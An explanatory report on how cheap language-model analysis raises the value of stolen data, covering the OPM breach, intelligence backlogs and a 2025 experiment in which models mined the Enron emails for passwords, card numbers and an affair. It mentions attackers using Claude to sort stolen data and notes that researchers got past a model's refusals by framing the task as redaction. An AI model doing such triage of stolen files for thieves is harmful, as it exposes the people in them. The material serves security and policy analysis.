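# How Cheap AI Analysis Changes the Harm from Stolen Data and Leaked Model Weights

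## How stolen files become harm

In a data breach, someone gains access to information that its holder meant to keep private. In most large breaches, the intruder also copies files out of the victim's systems, which security specialists call exfiltration. The files may be bank records, personnel forms, emails, engineering drawings or source code, and one theft can involve millions of them. Copying files costs little, but to get money, leverage or knowledge out of them, a thief has to find out what they contain, and until recently that meant paying people to read them.

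Much of that reading no longer needs people. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. It can summarise a contract or pick out the letters in a mailbox that touch on a lawsuit. An AI agent, today usually built on such a model, carries out tasks that take many steps. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes an agent as making plans, adapting as it goes and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Criminals already use agents. One had an agent choose which data to steal and then read the victims' financial files to set the ransom, according to Schneier on Security's *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*.

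### From copying to use

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes three tasks for a criminal who attacks for profit: choosing a target, getting in, and turning access into money. With stolen documents, the third task begins with triage, sorting a large set of files by likely value before anyone reads them closely. An intruder with the contents of a law firm's server might set aside the software installers and duplicate copies, then look first at the folders named after clients. The next stage is understanding, in which someone reads the promising files and works out what they mean. This often requires connecting files, since a payment in a spreadsheet may matter only when read with the email that explains it.

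The thief then has to check that a file shows what it seems to show, because a reader without the full story may misjudge it. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, made this point in a 2015 essay, *The Security Risks of Third-Party Data*, after intruders published the customer records of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. He wrote that an email address could be in that database for many reasons. Once the thief has checked the file, they can use it for fraud, blackmail, espionage, or building a rival product.

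The slowest of these steps limits the harm, and speeding up any other step does not increase it. When triage or understanding is the slowest step, the limit is an analysis bottleneck, meaning the thief has the files but lacks the time and money to find what matters in them.

Thieves who steal bank passwords are limited by how many people they can recruit to move the money. American rules require banks to reimburse customers for fraudulent electronic transfers, so banks make sure they can reverse any transfer that needs only a password. A thief therefore needs a "money mule", who accepts the stolen money into an ordinary account and sends it on by a method that can't be reversed. In an example from *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), a thief moves $9,000 to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the bank discovers the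 fraud, it takes back the $9,000, and the mule loses $8,100. Most mules complete only one transfer. The paper cites a Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. Passwords need no interpretation, so cheaper analysis would not have helped these thieves.

Documents are harder to profit from, and criminals long dealt with this by not reading them. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an equation. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a software weakness and building a tool to exploit it. The attacker pays that large cost up front and needs many victims to recover it, which leaves no money for studying each one. Attackers therefore had to choose between depth (much effort on one rich target) and breadth (the same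 crude treatment for everybody). Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, is the typical broad attack, because nearly everyone wants their files back. Many gangs now also threaten to publish the files they have copied, which is called data extortion, but those files are often gigabytes of material that may or may not be sensitive.

Language models reduce the work of sorting and understanding stolen files, so thieves have less need to choose which ones to examine. Models also help with some ways of using the files, such as drafting a blackmail note about an embarrassing letter. They cannot prevent a bank transfer from being reversed, but extortion avoids that obstacle because the victim sends the money. Cheap AI analysis should therefore have a visible effect on extortion sooner than on other crimes.

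### When reading a whole collection pays

A short inequality captures the economics. Let p be the share of documents in a collection that are worth something to the thief, r the share of those that the reader finds (the reader's recall), V the value of each one found, and c the cost of reading one document. Reading N documents brings in p × r × V × N and costs c × N. Reading the whole collection therefore pays when

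p × r × V > c.

The left-hand side is the break-even reading cost, the cost per document below which the work makes a profit.

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) derives the closest published result to this rule, for victims instead of documents. Attacking everybody is profitable only if the share of targets that would yield anything exceeds C / (G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a successful one. If one target in a hundred would yield anything, the net gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. G + C is what a successful attack brings in before costs, so Herley's condition is the rule above with perfect recall.

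In a hypothetical case, an intruder holds a million documents, one in 10,000 contains a secret worth $500, and the reader finds 80 per cent of these secrets. Reading therefore breaks even at four cents a document. Human readers at $2 a document would cost $2 million and bring in $40,000, so the files stay unread. If the cost falls a thousandfold, to a fifth of a cent, reading them all costs $2,000 and leaves $38,000 of the $40,000. To break even at $2 a document, the intruder would need a $500 secret in one of every 200 files, or secrets worth $25,000 each at the original frequency. At a fifth of a cent, one file in 200,000 is enough, or secrets worth $25 each.

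So the collections that become worth searching are those where secrets are rare or sell for little. Richer collections were already worth reading by hand, so AI saves the thief money and time but may find little that a patient human staff would have missed. The thousandfold drop in price is only an illustration, but prices have fallen fast. Carlini and colleagues found that a small model from 2024 picked out passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had at its launch, at about a hundredth of the price.

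The rule leaves out the effort of checking leads, and researchers differ on how much that matters. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model's errors matter little to a criminal, because if 10 per cent of attempts fail, the criminal loses only 10 per cent of the value. This holds as long as false leads take almost no time or money to follow. Herley showed how quickly false leads accumulate when good targets are rare. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the signs used to choose targets must be about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones.

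The same arithmetic applies to files. Suppose that in the invented collection one flagged document in 20 is genuine (a precision of 5 per cent), and a person spends $20 checking each flag. The 80 real finds then come with 1,520 false ones. Checking all 1,600 costs $32,000, which cuts the profit from $38,000 to $6,000. At a precision of 4 per cent, checking uses up the whole $40,000, so the scheme would make no profit even if reading were free. A blackmailer can avoid this cost by sending threats without checking, but a spy has to check before deciding whether to approach a possible recruit.

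The rule also leaves out two things that help the thief. First, the thief can use a keyword search or folder names to narrow the pile before reading, which can raise p for the files that remain. Second, the rule counts files one by one, but a model that reads a whole mailbox together may discover a relationship that no single email reveals.

### Records, know-how and model weights

How much cheap AI analysis matters depends on what the thief took. Personal and business records, such as medical files, emails, contracts and payrolls, are valuable for the facts in them. Cheap analysis directly affects the theft of these records because the thief has to read them, or have AI read them, to find those facts.

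A company's know-how, meaning its designs and working methods, is harder to use because someone has to read the files and then make what they describe. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money, even with espionage. In a companion piece for The Washington Post, they pointed to jet engines, where deviations of a tenth of a millimetre matter and where China at the time lacked the necessary materials and processes. They allowed that a country already close to the end may need only one missing detail, since engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last tenth of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. The value of stolen know-how therefore depends heavily on how much the thief already knows.

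Model weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. They determine how the model weighs different parts of its input, and so define its behaviour (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). A thief uses stolen weights by running the model, not by reading them. According to RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, this requires only two other things, enough computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into. RAND estimates that the computing costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The architecture is compact enough for an engineer to remember and take elsewhere, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes.

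The difficulty of analyzing stolen data therefore never protected model weights. Secrecy protects them, and some developers choose to give it up by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Someone with the weights of a capable model can also run it on private hardware and have it read stolen documents, without any AI company being able to notice or refuse.

### Why large thefts have often done little damage

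Many large thefts may have done little damage mainly because the thieves left most of the data unread. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of cyber conflict, made an early version of this argument about state espionage in the Belfer Center's *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (2015). He wrote that Chinese operators faced "information overload" and struggled to make sense of petabytes of stolen data. Schneier's *AI and Spying* (2026) argues more generally that the need for human labour has always limited mass spying, and that AI will make troves that nobody could process searchable in bulk, including retrospectively. If so, files that a thief took years ago and kept without reading have also become more valuable.

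Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also judged, in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), that AI would "almost certainly" make attacks more damaging because attackers could analyse stolen data faster and more effectively. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to process such data. Neither assessment describes a specific case, and the forecast of faster analysis does not show that slow analysis had limited the damage before.

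Several other explanations fit the same history. The thief may have had no motive to exploit the people in the files. The Ashley Madison intruders said their quarrel was with the company, and Lindsay thought states lacked the incentive to cause real harm. The data may also have gone out of date, because customers change passwords and banks cancel cards, although birth dates and diagnoses stay accurate. Or thieves may have feared arrest, since every fraudulent transfer risks leaving a trail. Under any of these explanations, cheaper analysis of the files would change little.

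Perhaps there was no buyer. Florêncio and Herley mention bank credentials with a face value of $10 million offered for $500, and they knew of no published account of anyone observing such a sale being completed. For passwords, this suggests that stolen credentials are hard to use. For unread documents, a low price could also mean that buyers won't bid much because they can't tell what a collection contains. A seller could now use a language model to describe the contents.

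The last competing view is that the damage was not small. In 2014 North Korea stole and published gigabytes of email from the film studio Sony Pictures. Reporters focused on the executives' messages and passed over the private correspondence of thousands of other employees. As Schneier observed in a 2015 essay, nobody knows what happened when friends and relatives searched it. The stolen Ashley Madison records did visible harm, including broken marriages and suicides, without any analysis by the thieves. Anyone could search the records by email address, and members of the public did so.

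These examples narrow the claim. It cannot explain the case of stolen passwords, which anyone could understand but few could turn into money, and it explains only part of the difficulty of copying an engine. It is most plausible when someone who benefits from knowledge alone, such as an extortionist or an intelligence service, holds a large amount of ordinary prose. Even then, experts disagree about states. Carlini and colleagues limit their argument to criminals because, in their view, states already have all the resources they need, but Lindsay described a state that could not keep up with the material it stole.

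## The OPM theft and the intelligence agencies' backlog of unread files

In the summer of 2015, the United States disclosed that intruders had copied personnel files and background investigations from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce and at that time also vetted people for security clearances. The theft offers some evidence against Lindsay's description, published the same year, of Chinese spies as overwhelmed by their own stolen data.

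### What the intruders took

OPM found two thefts. In the first, according to OPM's *Background Investigations Incident FAQs* (2015), the intruders took the names, birth dates, home addresses and Social Security numbers of 4.2 million current and former federal employees. The second involved background investigation records on 19.7 million people who had applied for an investigation and 1.8 million others, mostly their spouses or partners, for a total of 21.5 million. Because 3.6 million people were affected by both thefts, the two together affected 22.1 million people.

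The background files were much more detailed than the other set. Applicants for sensitive posts had to list their past addresses and jobs, their relatives and close friends, the foreign countries they had visited and the people they knew there. They also had to disclose illegal drug use and treatment for mental illness. Some files included findings from investigators' interviews. So a single file could mix form fields, which any database can sort, with prose that somebody has to read.

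Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) gives the order of the thefts, drawing on the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). The intruders first took manuals and possibly other, unidentified files. They copied the background investigations in July and August 2014 and the 4.2 million personnel records that December. On 26 March 2015, less than a month before OPM noticed the intrusion, they took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

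American officials named China as the leading suspect, and its Foreign Ministry dismissed the claim as "absurd logic" (The Japan Times, 2015). The US government openly accused China in 2020, when Attorney General William Barr announced charges against four Chinese soldiers over the theft of credit records from Equifax. He listed the OPM files among other Chinese thefts, including those from the hotel chain Marriott and the health insurer Anthem. Barr said the stolen data could help China build AI tools and "intelligence targeting packages" (*Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*).

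### Evidence that China used the files

In July 2015 OPM had no information suggesting that anyone had misused the data. By the end of August the country's counterintelligence chief, William Evanina, had told the Los Angeles Times that foreign services had "absolutely" used data from breaches to unmask American agents. Two unnamed officials told the newspaper that cross-referencing the OPM files with other stolen data had exposed a group of technical experts who had helped with covert operations abroad, according to Ars Technica's *China and Russia cross-referencing OPM data, other hacks to out US spies* (2015). A month later, the CIA was reported to have pulled officers out of the Beijing embassy as a precaution, according to a report relayed by Dissent (2015) in *CIA Withdrew Officers From US Embassy In Beijing After OPM Breach*. This precaution would have harmed the CIA's work even if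 nobody in China had opened a file.

An undercover officer could be at risk even without a file at OPM. CIA officers abroad often pose as diplomats, and some security-conscious agencies did not vet their staff through OPM. As War on the Rocks explained, someone checking whether a supposed diplomat worked for the CIA could search for her in the stolen records, and her absence would suggest that she did.

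The check is crude, because people can be missing from the files for innocent reasons. For example, OPM thought the intruders were less likely to have the files of people investigated only before 2000. Suppose an embassy has 200 accredited Americans, ten of them CIA officers, and 5 per cent of the genuine diplomats are missing. The check then produces about 20 names, half of them CIA officers. That list would be useful to a surveillance team, but a program that compares two tables could have produced it in 2015, so language models add almost nothing to this use of the data.

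The fullest account of what happened next is Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe*, a 2020 article based mostly on unnamed former officials. Three of them said that from around 2013 Chinese intelligence was quickly identifying undercover CIA staff who flew into African and European countries. In some cases, surveillance began as soon as the officer cleared passport control. The CIA had no proof of how China did it, but officials there believed that Chinese analysts had combined several stolen collections, matching career histories from OPM with travel records to find people whose travel resembled a spy's.

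The dates fit this explanation badly. The exposures began around 2013, but the intruders copied the background files in mid-2014. An earlier theft is possible, since officials told Foreign Policy that they had known of an initial intrusion in 2012, and the date of the first compromise remains unclear. But China also had other records that could expose an officer who travelled under two names, even without the OPM files. By about 2010 its security services were building databases of flights and passenger lists, and they had also stolen biometric data from Bangkok's international airport. Foreign Policy traced the CIA's worst loss of the period, the killing or imprisonment of dozens of its sources inside China between 2010 and 2012, to a flaw in the system the agency used to communicate with them.

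Some specialists doubted from the start that the damage would be great. The Council on Foreign Relations published an argument that the United States could limit its losses because it knew what the thieves had. Duyane Norman, a former senior CIA official, told Foreign Policy that good officers already assumed their cover might fail and relied on their methods instead. The public evidence makes it likely that China used the OPM files to identify some Americans, but it does not show how many, or how much the files added to what China already had.

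### Who could process the haul

Foreign Policy's sources also contradict Lindsay on China's capacity. A former senior official of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic surveillance, said that in about 2010 to 2012 Chinese agencies moved from merely stealing large collections of data to sifting them quickly. In a later article in the series, republished by The Business Standard as *Tech giants are giving China a vital edge in espionage*, current and former American officials attributed this capacity to private technology companies, which they said Chinese spy agencies ordered to clean and organise stolen data, including the OPM files, for analysis. One official named Alibaba and Baidu, neither of which replied to Foreign Policy.

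American agencies worked slowly through the same records to try to reconstruct what China now knew. "It took us forever to condition" the OPM data, a senior intelligence official said. He contrasted this with China's ability to hand the work to its largest companies, a comparison that suits an official who wants more resources. If he was right, analysis was a real bottleneck for Washington and a much smaller one for Beijing, before language models could have helped either. Cheap AI analysis would then mainly save money for a state with companies like Alibaba. It would make a bigger difference to smaller states that can steal files but have no such companies.

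*Intelligence in a Data-Driven Age* (Weinbaum and Shanahan, 2018) argued that the stolen files could be used for more than identifying spies. Cortney Weinbaum was a researcher at RAND, and Jack Shanahan was the Air Force general in charge of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to have AI examine drone video. They thought the OPM files alone gave an adversary enough to design a covert influence campaign around each military leader or policymaker. Adding Equifax's financial records, Yahoo's email records and Anthem's medical information would let algorithms tailor each campaign closely to its target. They noted that advertisers already predict which car or toothbrush a person will buy, and expected the same techniques to reveal a person's weaknesses in as much detail as a psychological profile.

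The files are easy to join, since both the OPM and the Equifax data contain names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. It is less certain that one adversary held all four collections. Barr blamed China for three of them and did not mention Yahoo, and in 2017 American prosecutors had charged two Russian intelligence officers over a theft from Yahoo. The comparison with advertising is also imperfect, because an advertiser sees millions of purchases and can correct its predictions, while someone trying to sway a general seldom learns what worked. When Barr announced the Equifax charges, more than two years after that theft, the FBI's deputy director said there was no indication so far that anyone had used the data, including against officials, according to a news report reposted by Brewminate.

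Weinbaum and Shanahan wrote before language models could reliably read long documents, and their algorithms would have worked best on tables of purchases, debts and diagnoses. Models can now also read an investigator's notes on a troubled marriage. This makes the profile Weinbaum and Shanahan described easier to build, but no more effective at changing somebody's mind.

### What American agencies left unread

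The best figures for an intelligence backlog come from the United States. After invading Iraq in 2003, it captured the files of Saddam Hussein's government and loaded many of them into a database called HARMONY. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Data Mining Iraqi Documents* (2005), a memo to the Secretary of Defense, reported that HARMONY held nearly 700,000 documents and that translators had finished fewer than 47,000, or under 7 per cent.

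A press article that Euroblogger (2006) reproduced gave a lower share because it counted everything captured, not only what was in the database. In nearly three years, analysts had thoroughly examined 50,000 of the 2 million items captured in Afghanistan and Iraq (2.5 per cent). At that rate, the rest would have taken more than a century. Michael Tanji, who had helped to lead the work for 18 months, said that "our great-grandchildren will still be sorting through this stuff". Neither share shows how many documents a linguist had glanced at and put aside.

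Most of the translated documents concerned weapons of mass destruction, the subject that mattered most to the government. Like a thief with limited money, the analysts had first read the files they expected to be most valuable. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) proposed to make the rest searchable by computer and to open an archive at a university. In 2006 the government put many of the papers on a public website without understanding what they contained, hoping that volunteers would translate them. It closed the site that November after weapons experts warned that some of the documents amounted to a basic guide to building an atomic bomb.

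By 2018 the backlog included sensor data as well as paper. Weinbaum and Shanahan described plans for thousands of unmanned aircraft, ships and vehicles, with no clear plan for analysing what they would record. Officials used the term "success catastrophes" for collection that works so well that analysts cannot cope. Much of the difficulty was in getting access to the data. Agencies kept it in different formats and in systems that did not connect, so analysts often could not reach a file that would have helped them. A language model does not solve that problem unless someone gives it access to the files.

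### Why reading more may not mean knowing more

Scholars of intelligence have long doubted that reading everything would prevent the worst failures. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter examined why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government that was reading Japan's diplomatic cables. She distinguished signals, the evidence that points to a particular danger, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. American codebreakers had translated the request by early October. But Japan was asking for shipping news from many other ports too, so the officers who saw the message took it for another routine request, and its significance became obvious only after the attack.

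Wohlstetter's history also describes a translation backlog. Several messages sent to and from Honolulu in the last days before the attack were still untranslated when it began. Faster translation would have delivered these in time, but it would not have helped with the September request, which people had read and misjudged.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the leaders who receive intelligence analysis make the crucial mistakes most often, analysts sometimes, and the people who collect the information seldom. Leaders go wrong because they are too busy to think about the analysis or because it conflicts with what they already believe. Betts also doubted that warning leaders more readily would solve the problem, because more warnings mean more false alarms, and after enough of those a leader stops reacting. An AI that reads every intercepted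 message and reports each suspicious one would have the same problem.

Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, described the best-known experiment on the subject in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The psychologist Paul Slovic showed eight experienced handicappers, people who predict horse races, a list of 88 facts that a typical record gives about a horse, such as the weight it will carry or the days since its last race. Each handicapper chose the 5 facts he would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. Slovic then gave them real data from 40 past races, with the names removed, and asked them to rank the top five horses in each. They predicted every race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts per horse, and stated their confidence each time.

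On average, the handicappers' accuracy did not change as they received more facts. Two improved, three got worse and three stayed the same, but all eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence roughly matched their results with five facts and was far too high with 40. Heuer concluded that experienced analysts usually have the minimum information they need for a judgement early on, and that much of what they receive later makes them more confident but not more accurate.

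The study is small, and its design limits how well its findings apply to a stolen archive. Each handicapper received his most useful facts first, so the later ones were already less useful. Unread files aren't sorted by usefulness, and the one that matters may be the last in the pile. Heuer distinguished two kinds of analysis. In one, everybody agrees on how to reach the answer, and accuracy depends mainly on having complete and correct data. His example was assessing how ready a military unit is for combat. In the other, such as predicting what a foreign leader will do, analysts have no agreed method, and their theory matters more than the volume of data.

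An AI that reads everything should therefore help most with searches, such as finding which diplomats are missing from a personnel file or looking for passwords in a mailbox. When its users want to forecast a war, the same AI may give them 40 facts instead of five and make them more confident but no more accurate. A spy agency that has stolen millions of files will want both searches and forecasts, but an extortionist mostly needs to find embarrassing or valuable documents.

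### Where agencies now use language models

Agencies had automated some of their reading years earlier. According to The Intercept (2015), the NSA was already using speech recognition to turn recorded calls into text, which a second program translated into English. Language models extend this to documents of almost any kind. *Augmenting Foreign Materiel Exploitation*, a brochure from the contractor Riverside Research, describes a prototype for an Air Force intelligence squadron that studies captured foreign equipment. The prototype's models translate, summarise and label the files on recovered devices so that engineers can decide which to open. Because the brochure is meant to sell the contractor's work, it is better evidence of what the squadron wanted than of how well the tool works.

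In June 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said AI tools had searched files on the assassination of John F. Kennedy for anything that should stay secret, much faster than people reading every page. Attackers use models for the same kind of work. In a 2025 espionage campaign, they used Anthropic's model Claude to sort much of the data they stole.

How much collected material an agency can analyse depends on its organisation as well as its software. By February 2026 the DIA had merged its centre for captured media with its open-source centre, after staff cuts and a review that found duplicated technical work. Kirkpatrick, a DIA official, said the new centre was doing "a lot more in-depth analysis" of collected material, according to Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026). Kirkpatrick credited the gain to bringing the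 two teams together.

As machines take over the first reading, people still have to decide what to look for, check the results and act on them. American officials faced all three tasks when they tried to reconstruct what China knew. After processing the OPM, Equifax, Anthem and Marriott data, they had information on almost everybody, but they needed separate intelligence about China's interests to work out whom it would want to target. Then someone had to sit down with each likely target and warn them.

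Weinbaum and Shanahan worried most about how to check an algorithm's conclusions. Its operators may not be able to follow how it reached them, and an adversary who knows that machines will read a collection can plant false records in it. After the OPM theft, some American officials feared that China had secretly altered people's files to gain a hold over them later. Weinbaum and Shanahan also foresaw that, to connect everything, an algorithm would have to see files its users lack permission to read, which would undermine the old rule that people see only what their work requires.

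### Old thefts that become more useful

A thief who cannot use a file today can keep it, since storage costs little. Stolen fingerprints may still become useful later because people cannot change them. OPM acknowledged this possibility when it raised its count of people with stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million to 5.6 million. Schumach (2015) wrote in *Statement by OPM Press Secretary Sam Schumach on Background Investigations Incident* that federal experts believed the scope for misusing fingerprints was limited, but that this "could change over time as technology evolves".

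The same holds for text when the cost of reading falls faster than the value of the contents. Suppose reading a collection today would cost 50 times what its contents are worth. If their value halves every five years and the cost of reading halves every year, reading the collection becomes worthwhile after about seven years, when the contents still have over a third of their original value. Much of the information in an OPM background file, such as relatives abroad or past drug use, hardly goes out of date. Some applicants have also become more interesting, because someone who was 25 in 2014 is now in their late thirties and may hold a senior post.

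Encrypted data can also be stored until someone is able to read it. When two computers set up a private connection, they usually agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that anyone on the line can record. Working out the key from these messages requires solving a mathematical problem that is too hard for present computers. If the problem later becomes easy, anyone who recorded the connection can recover the key and read the conversation. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". For years they worried mainly about quantum computers, which could solve some of these problems quickly, and the US standards agency NIST has issued post-quantum standards based on different mathematical problems.

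AI has now added a second reason to worry. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive American government networks to move to post-quantum cryptography at once, after AI companies told the government of discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use today (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Urges Immediate Move to Post-Quantum Encryption After AI Cryptography Warnings*). The agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Officials saw no immediate threat, but researchers expect the attacks to improve (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

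Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

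Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected systems, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses would let an attacker decrypt any recorded traffic. A flaw in the way computers agree on keys might make that possible. A flaw in digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, would let an attacker forge new messages but not read old ones. The companies also have not disclosed how much computing an attack would take. If it took a lot, it would be worth using only on selected recordings.

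Changing to the new standards protects only what people send afterwards, because copies that someone has already made remain encrypted under the old system. If the old system fails, the collector will be able to read years of other people's messages but will still need to find the ones that matter. Language models have made that search much cheaper since the recording began.

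## The 2025 experiment that had language models read the Enron emails

In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and Carnegie Mellon University reported how well the language models of the time could find secrets that a criminal might sell or use for blackmail. They mainly used the emails of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The collection contains half a million messages that 150 employees sent or received. It has been public since 2002, so the researchers could search it as a thief would without stealing anything.

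The paper starts from an equation for the value of an attack:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a weakness and building the exploit

Suppose the weakness and the exploit cost $50,000, the attack reaches 1,000 computers, and each computer brings in $100. The attacker makes a profit of $50,000. Targeting a less popular program seldom helps, because a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but nowhere near 1,000 times cheaper. Attackers therefore prefer popular software, which gives them too many victims to exploit each one in depth. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could let attackers do that even with many victims.

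The equation has no separate term for the cost of reading, so that cost is subtracted from the profit per victim. If a model reads the files on the 1,000 computers for $20 per computer, the reading is profitable if it raises the average takings per computer by more than $20. Most owners will have nothing they would pay to hide. If one owner in 100 pays, that payment has to exceed $2,000, the cost of reading the files on 100 computers.

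The researchers also tested how models affect the last term, the cost of finding a weakness. For $270, Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined 200 little-used Chrome extensions and reported 54 weaknesses. The researchers confirmed 19, three of them severe, but judged the method too expensive to be profitable at the time. Their reading tests measured how much a thief could learn from files already stolen.

### Passwords in half a million emails

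Companies use "data loss prevention" software to find sensitive details in their own files before an employee sends them to the wrong person. Carlini and colleagues ran Google's version over the Enron emails for about $1.50. It found just over 300 passwords, with a precision (the share of flagged items that were passwords) slightly below 70 per cent. A language model found more than 600, with a precision above 95 per cent. The model also did better on credit card and social security numbers.

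The cheapest models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost $60 to $100 for the whole collection, at least 40 times as much as the standard tool. The researchers calculated that the extra cost was worth paying if a password was worth more than 40 cents, or a card number more than $4.48. The threshold for card numbers is higher because the extra cost was spread over far fewer of them.

### An affair in one employee's mailbox

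A program can recognise many passwords by their form or by the words next to them, but an affair may show only in how differently a man writes to two women. To test for secrets like this, the researchers sorted the emails into 150 overlapping collections, one for each employee, and gave each collection to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their prompt asked it to describe everyone the employee was emailing and did not mention affairs.

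In a trader's mailbox, the model identified one correspondent as his wife, partly because the two discussed groceries and errands. It described another, a colleague, as someone he flirted with and met in secret, and concluded that he was having an affair. Carlini and colleagues report that this was correct and that no other model they tried could reliably find the affair. They also report that running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole dataset would cost several thousand dollars, which works out to $20 per mailbox if the total is $3,000.

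The test shows that a model can infer an affair from emails, but it cannot measure how often a model would miss one, because nobody has a full list of the affairs at Enron.

### Translations, phone calls, scans and photographs

Software that depends on hand-written rules works best in the languages those rules were written for. The researchers took 1,000 Enron documents, half of them containing passwords, and translated them into ten languages. The standard tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English. In Japanese it found 233 passwords, roughly 100 fewer than in English, and in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found only 21. The language model's count varied by no more than 6 per cent between languages. Translated American office mail may be easier to read than messages originally written in Arabic. Even so, the result suggests that models could remove much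 of the translation delay that held up work on the captured Iraqi documents in HARMONY.

For speech, the researchers used 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings, averaging about two minutes each. Google's experimental model gemini-exp-1206 transcribed each recording and rated it from 0 (no risk) to 5 (clear evidence of illegal activity). It found three conversations that plainly incriminated the company, and the whole run cost at most $15. In one of the three, a caller asked power plant staff to make up a reason for a shutdown so that it would not look planned. A second model then searched the transcripts for personal matters, for under $2, and found an employee who was quietly applying for another job and whose father was in failing health.

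Older software has more trouble with scans because it has to turn the image into text before searching it. In March 2025 the US government released 83,741 scanned pages about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, many with people's social security numbers still legible. A model that looked directly at the images reported 767 different numbers, of which the researchers confirmed 708 (92.3 per cent). Tesseract, a widely used text-recognition program, transcribed only 369 of the numbers correctly. The standard search tool, run on Tesseract's output, recognised only 142. Some of the rest had lost the words "social security number", which the tool relies on.

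The model did this only when the researchers told it that they wanted to redact the pages. It still refused for 1,067 pages, or 1.3 per cent, and the researchers did not try a better pretext.

Two tests used pictures. In the first, an open-weight model described 540 photos that one author had taken on a phone in 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarised the descriptions. The summary included relatives' names, birth dates and addresses, a record of the author's travels, and medical information from a photographed invoice.

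The second test used a million random images from LAION, a public collection of pictures from the web. The model flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 were. Most of the others were stock photos or similar images, such as pictures of mock credit cards. The model wrongly flagged only about one image in 5,000, but real finds were even rarer, so false alarms outnumbered them by more than 16 to one.

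### The cost compared with human readers

A person who reads one email a minute and earns $30 an hour would cost 50 cents per email. Reading half a million emails would cost $250,000 and take more than four years of full-time work. The model that found the passwords cost between a hundredth and a fiftieth of a cent per email, or 2,500 to 4,200 times less.

The model found about one password in every 830 emails, so the search breaks even if each password is worth 10 to 17 cents. If a person did the reading and found the same 600 passwords, each would have to be worth more than $400. The table gives the cost per genuine find for each test with a published price, which is also what a find must be worth on average for that search to break even.

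| Test by Carlini and colleagues | Material | Genuine finds | Cost of the run | Cost per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, standard tool | 500,000 emails | just over 300 | $1.50 | half a cent |
| Passwords, language model | 500,000 emails | over 600 | $60–100 | 10–17 cents |
| Incriminating calls | 680 recordings | 3 | up to $15 | up to $5 |
| Financial images | 1,000,000 pictures | 12 | about $10,000 | about $830 |
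| Affair | 150 mailboxes | 1 | several thousand dollars | several thousand dollars |

Comparing the model with a human reader overstates its advantage for passwords. A thief did not need to pay a human reader $250,000 to find them, because a $1.50 program already found half of them, at a lower cost per password than the model. The analysis bottleneck applied only to secrets that such programs cannot recognise, like the affair, which took an expensive human reader to find.

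The human could also be much cheaper. Someone paid $3 an hour to skim each email for five seconds would get through the collection for about $2,100, less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would probably cost, and might well notice the flirting. So in 2025 the model's advantage in finding the affair may have been mostly speed and needing no accomplices who could talk. The gap is also narrow for pictures. The image test cost about a cent per picture, while a person paid $30 an hour who spent five seconds on each would cost about four cents.

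### Weak points in the evidence

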